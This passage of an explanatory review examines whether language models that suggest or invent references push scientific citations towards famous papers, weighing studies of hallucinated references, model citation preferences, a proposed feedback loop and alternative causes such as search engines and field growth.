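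Authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher's profile. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in the comparison group. This baseline is high, because authors whose work people cite are already more prominent than the average scientist.

The researchers' method of linking names to profiles may have exaggerated the difference. They accepted a profile only if the citing paper was close in subject to that person's earlier work. When a reference is real, the true author is usually among the candidates, but a made-up name such as "J. Wang" can only be matched to someone who happens to fit, and a person with 300 papers is more likely to fit than a person with three.

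Even if the difference is as large as it looks, it concerns author names, not papers. A model that invents a reference will plausibly fill in the names that appear most often with that topic in its training data. The difference doesn't show that the model is also more likely to cite famous papers when its references are real. An invented reference also doesn't normally add to any real paper's citation count.

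Zhao and colleagues therefore also looked at the valid references in papers that contained unmatched ones, assuming that some of the valid references came from models too. Compared with references in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long bibliographies, these tended to be to work by more productive and more cited authors. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Inexperience could also explain the pattern, because newcomers may cite the best-known people in a field when they know few others. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those in a matched control group.

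### The proposed feedback loop

If models favour famous papers, their influence could build on itself:

1. Models suggest famous papers more often than human authors would cite them.
2. Authors keep the suggestions.
3. Famous papers gain citations at the expense of others.
4. Developers train new models on the resulting literature, where references to famous papers are even more common, and the new models suggest them more often still.

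Liu and colleagues warn that relying uncritically on models could entrench a core of canonical works, and Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn from today's invented references. Neither study traced the full feedback loop, in which references written by current models affect those written by later ones.

### Models suggest famous papers

Algaba and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, among others, have measured which works language models choose to cite. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on 1,746 language-processing papers, the models' preference for highly cited papers was strongest when they cited a work to support a claim. It was much weaker when they cited a work critically, and two of the six models then chose papers with fewer citations than the human authors did (0.78 times as many for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.88 for Qwen2.5 72B). But the works the models cited critically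 were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the human authors criticized.

In the co-author network, the human authors were on average 3.40 steps from the people they cited and 3.65 to 3.89 steps from the people the models cited. Human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases, and the models cited those same people in at most 1.6%. Liu and colleagues could calculate these distances for only about a quarter of the human citations and fewer of the models'.

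A model can cite people more distant from an author without citing a wider range of papers. If it recommends the same classic paper to a thousand authors, nearly all of them will be citing a stranger, but every bibliography will include that paper.

The results above describe sentences that models wrote for an experiment and that no author edited or published. Only the human references in the comparison come from published papers, which appeared at the 2025 ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of these conferences, most of them from 2025. Models probably wrote some of the "human" references in Liu and colleagues' data too, which would make the measured gap slightly too small.

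### Authors keep some of the suggestions

Invented references in published papers are good evidence that some authors keep the references a model gives them. In one case, an author has confirmed this. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a 2021 preprint of his, but the reference gave the journal as Nature and had a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from a language model. Google Scholar had still credited it to Cabanac, so a garbled reference can add to a real person's citations.

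Later checks remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. Some of the remaining references may cite real works that are missing from the databases, and an editor would have no reason to remove those.

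The real papers that models suggest matter much more to the feedback loop than the invented ones, but a correct reference looks the same whether a person or a model suggested it. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) calls for studies of how much scholars use these tools to find works to cite.

The number of invented references in papers is a poor guide to how many real references models suggested, because it also depends on how many inventions authors catch. As a rough calculation, suppose a model invents 20% of its references, near the low end of the rates Zhao and colleagues quote from experiments, and authors keep all the real ones. If authors also kept every invented reference, the 0.39% of arXiv references that are invented would imply that about another 1.6% are real references suggested by models. That figure would rise to about 16% if authors caught nine out of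 ten inventions.

### What happens to citations

Suppose each real suggestion replaces a work the author would otherwise have cited, and has three times as many citations as that work. If a share s of references changes, the geometric mean of the references' citation counts is multiplied by 3^s. For the shares above, the mean would rise by about 2% if s were 1.6%, and by about 19% if s were 16%.

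In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of abstracts to detect when preprint authors had started to write with a model. They linked the preprints to 101.6 million citations and compared each author's references before and after that point with those of authors who showed no sign of using a model. After adoption, the cited works were 0.379 years younger and had 2.34% lower citation impact, based on the average logarithm of their citation counts. Authors also became 11.9% more likely to cite books.

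Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar change in what people read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, visitors who came to arXiv from Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers, compared with visitors from Google.

This is real evidence against a strong effect up to mid-2024, but it has several weaknesses:

- Younger papers have had less time to collect citations. A difference of four and a half months in age could by itself account for much or all of the 2.34%.
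- The detector picks up model-written abstracts. An author who had ChatGPT polish the English but chose every reference alone counts as a user.
- The data end in June 2024, at about the time when, according to Zhao and colleagues, invented references began their steepest rise.
- Bing's chatbot searches the web, so its effect on readers says little about models that cite from memory.

Another dispute concerns how Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption. They counted authors as users from the first month in which the detector flagged one of their abstracts. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out that an author is more likely to be flagged in a month with more papers. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of n papers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, this chance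 is 10% for one paper and 41% for five.

Productivity can therefore seem to rise after "adoption" even if language models have no effect. Renault and colleagues found an equally large apparent increase when they replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Their criticism concerns the number of papers authors write. The average citation count of an author's references doesn't automatically rise with output, so the citation result may well hold, but they did not test it.

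Authors who use models may also have had different citation habits before they began using them. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) compares authors who apparently resisted AI in their writing with those who did not. Works up to seven years old made up a smaller share of the resistant authors' references in every period. The gap was 2.0 percentage points before 2023, 5.3 in 2023 and 2024, and 6.4 in 2025 and 2026. About a third of the latest gap existed before chatbots were common. The rest could be an effect of the tools, or the two groups' citation habits could have been diverging for other reasons.

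In health informatics, *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that papers with signs of model assistance cite more references, on a wider range of topics, than other recent papers. It did not measure how famous the cited works are, and a bibliography can cover many topics while citing only the best-known paper on each. Longer reference lists matter for the loop because an author who adds a famous paper without dropping an obscure one reduces the obscure paper's share of all citations but not its citation count.

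None of these studies shows that citations as a whole have become more concentrated since chatbots spread. Kusumegi and colleagues come closest to testing this, and their result suggests that citations have broadened slightly.

### Whether later models would amplify the change

Part of the last step is well supported. Models recall text better when it occurs more often in their training data, and developers train them on open-access papers. But nobody has trained one model on the literature from before chatbots and another on the literature since, and compared the papers they recommend. Alemohammad and colleagues added model-written papers to the list of candidates over repeated rounds without retraining the models, so they did not test this step either.

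Extra citations probably have only a small effect on recall. On the line that Niimi fitted for GPT-4.1, 10% more citations would raise the similarity between the reference GPT-4.1 writes for a paper and the correct one by only 0.088 × ln 1.1, or less than 0.01. The effect would be even weaker if developers removed repeated text from their training data.

The number of citations a paper has could affect whether a model suggests it more than how well the model recalls it. If a model picks papers in proportion to how often it has seen them, 10% more citations would mean 10% more suggestions. How repetition affects a model's choices is the least understood part of the feedback loop.

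### Other reasons for concentration

A future shift in citations towards older and more famous papers would not show that chatbots were the cause, because search engines were directing researchers to the same papers long before chatbots were available. According to an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, researchers have found a rising proportion of citations to older articles, and suspect that hurried authors cite whatever appears on the first page of Google Scholar. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* suggests that models may reinforce trends that search engines began, and that large-scale effects will probably be hard to trace to generative AI.

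Growth in the number of papers can also widen the gap. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 5% of them cite a certain classic, giving it 50 citations a year. If the field doubles in size and citation habits stay the same, the classic will get 100. A typical new paper will get no more than before, because twice as many papers could cite it but twice as many new papers will be competing for those citations. Chatbots may contribute to this growth by making papers quicker to write, regardless of which references they suggest.

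*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that among papers that use AI as a research tool, about 20% receive 80% of the citations, a more unequal split than among other papers in the same fields. As more scientists use AI in their research, citations overall could become more concentrated, even if no author used a chatbot to choose references.
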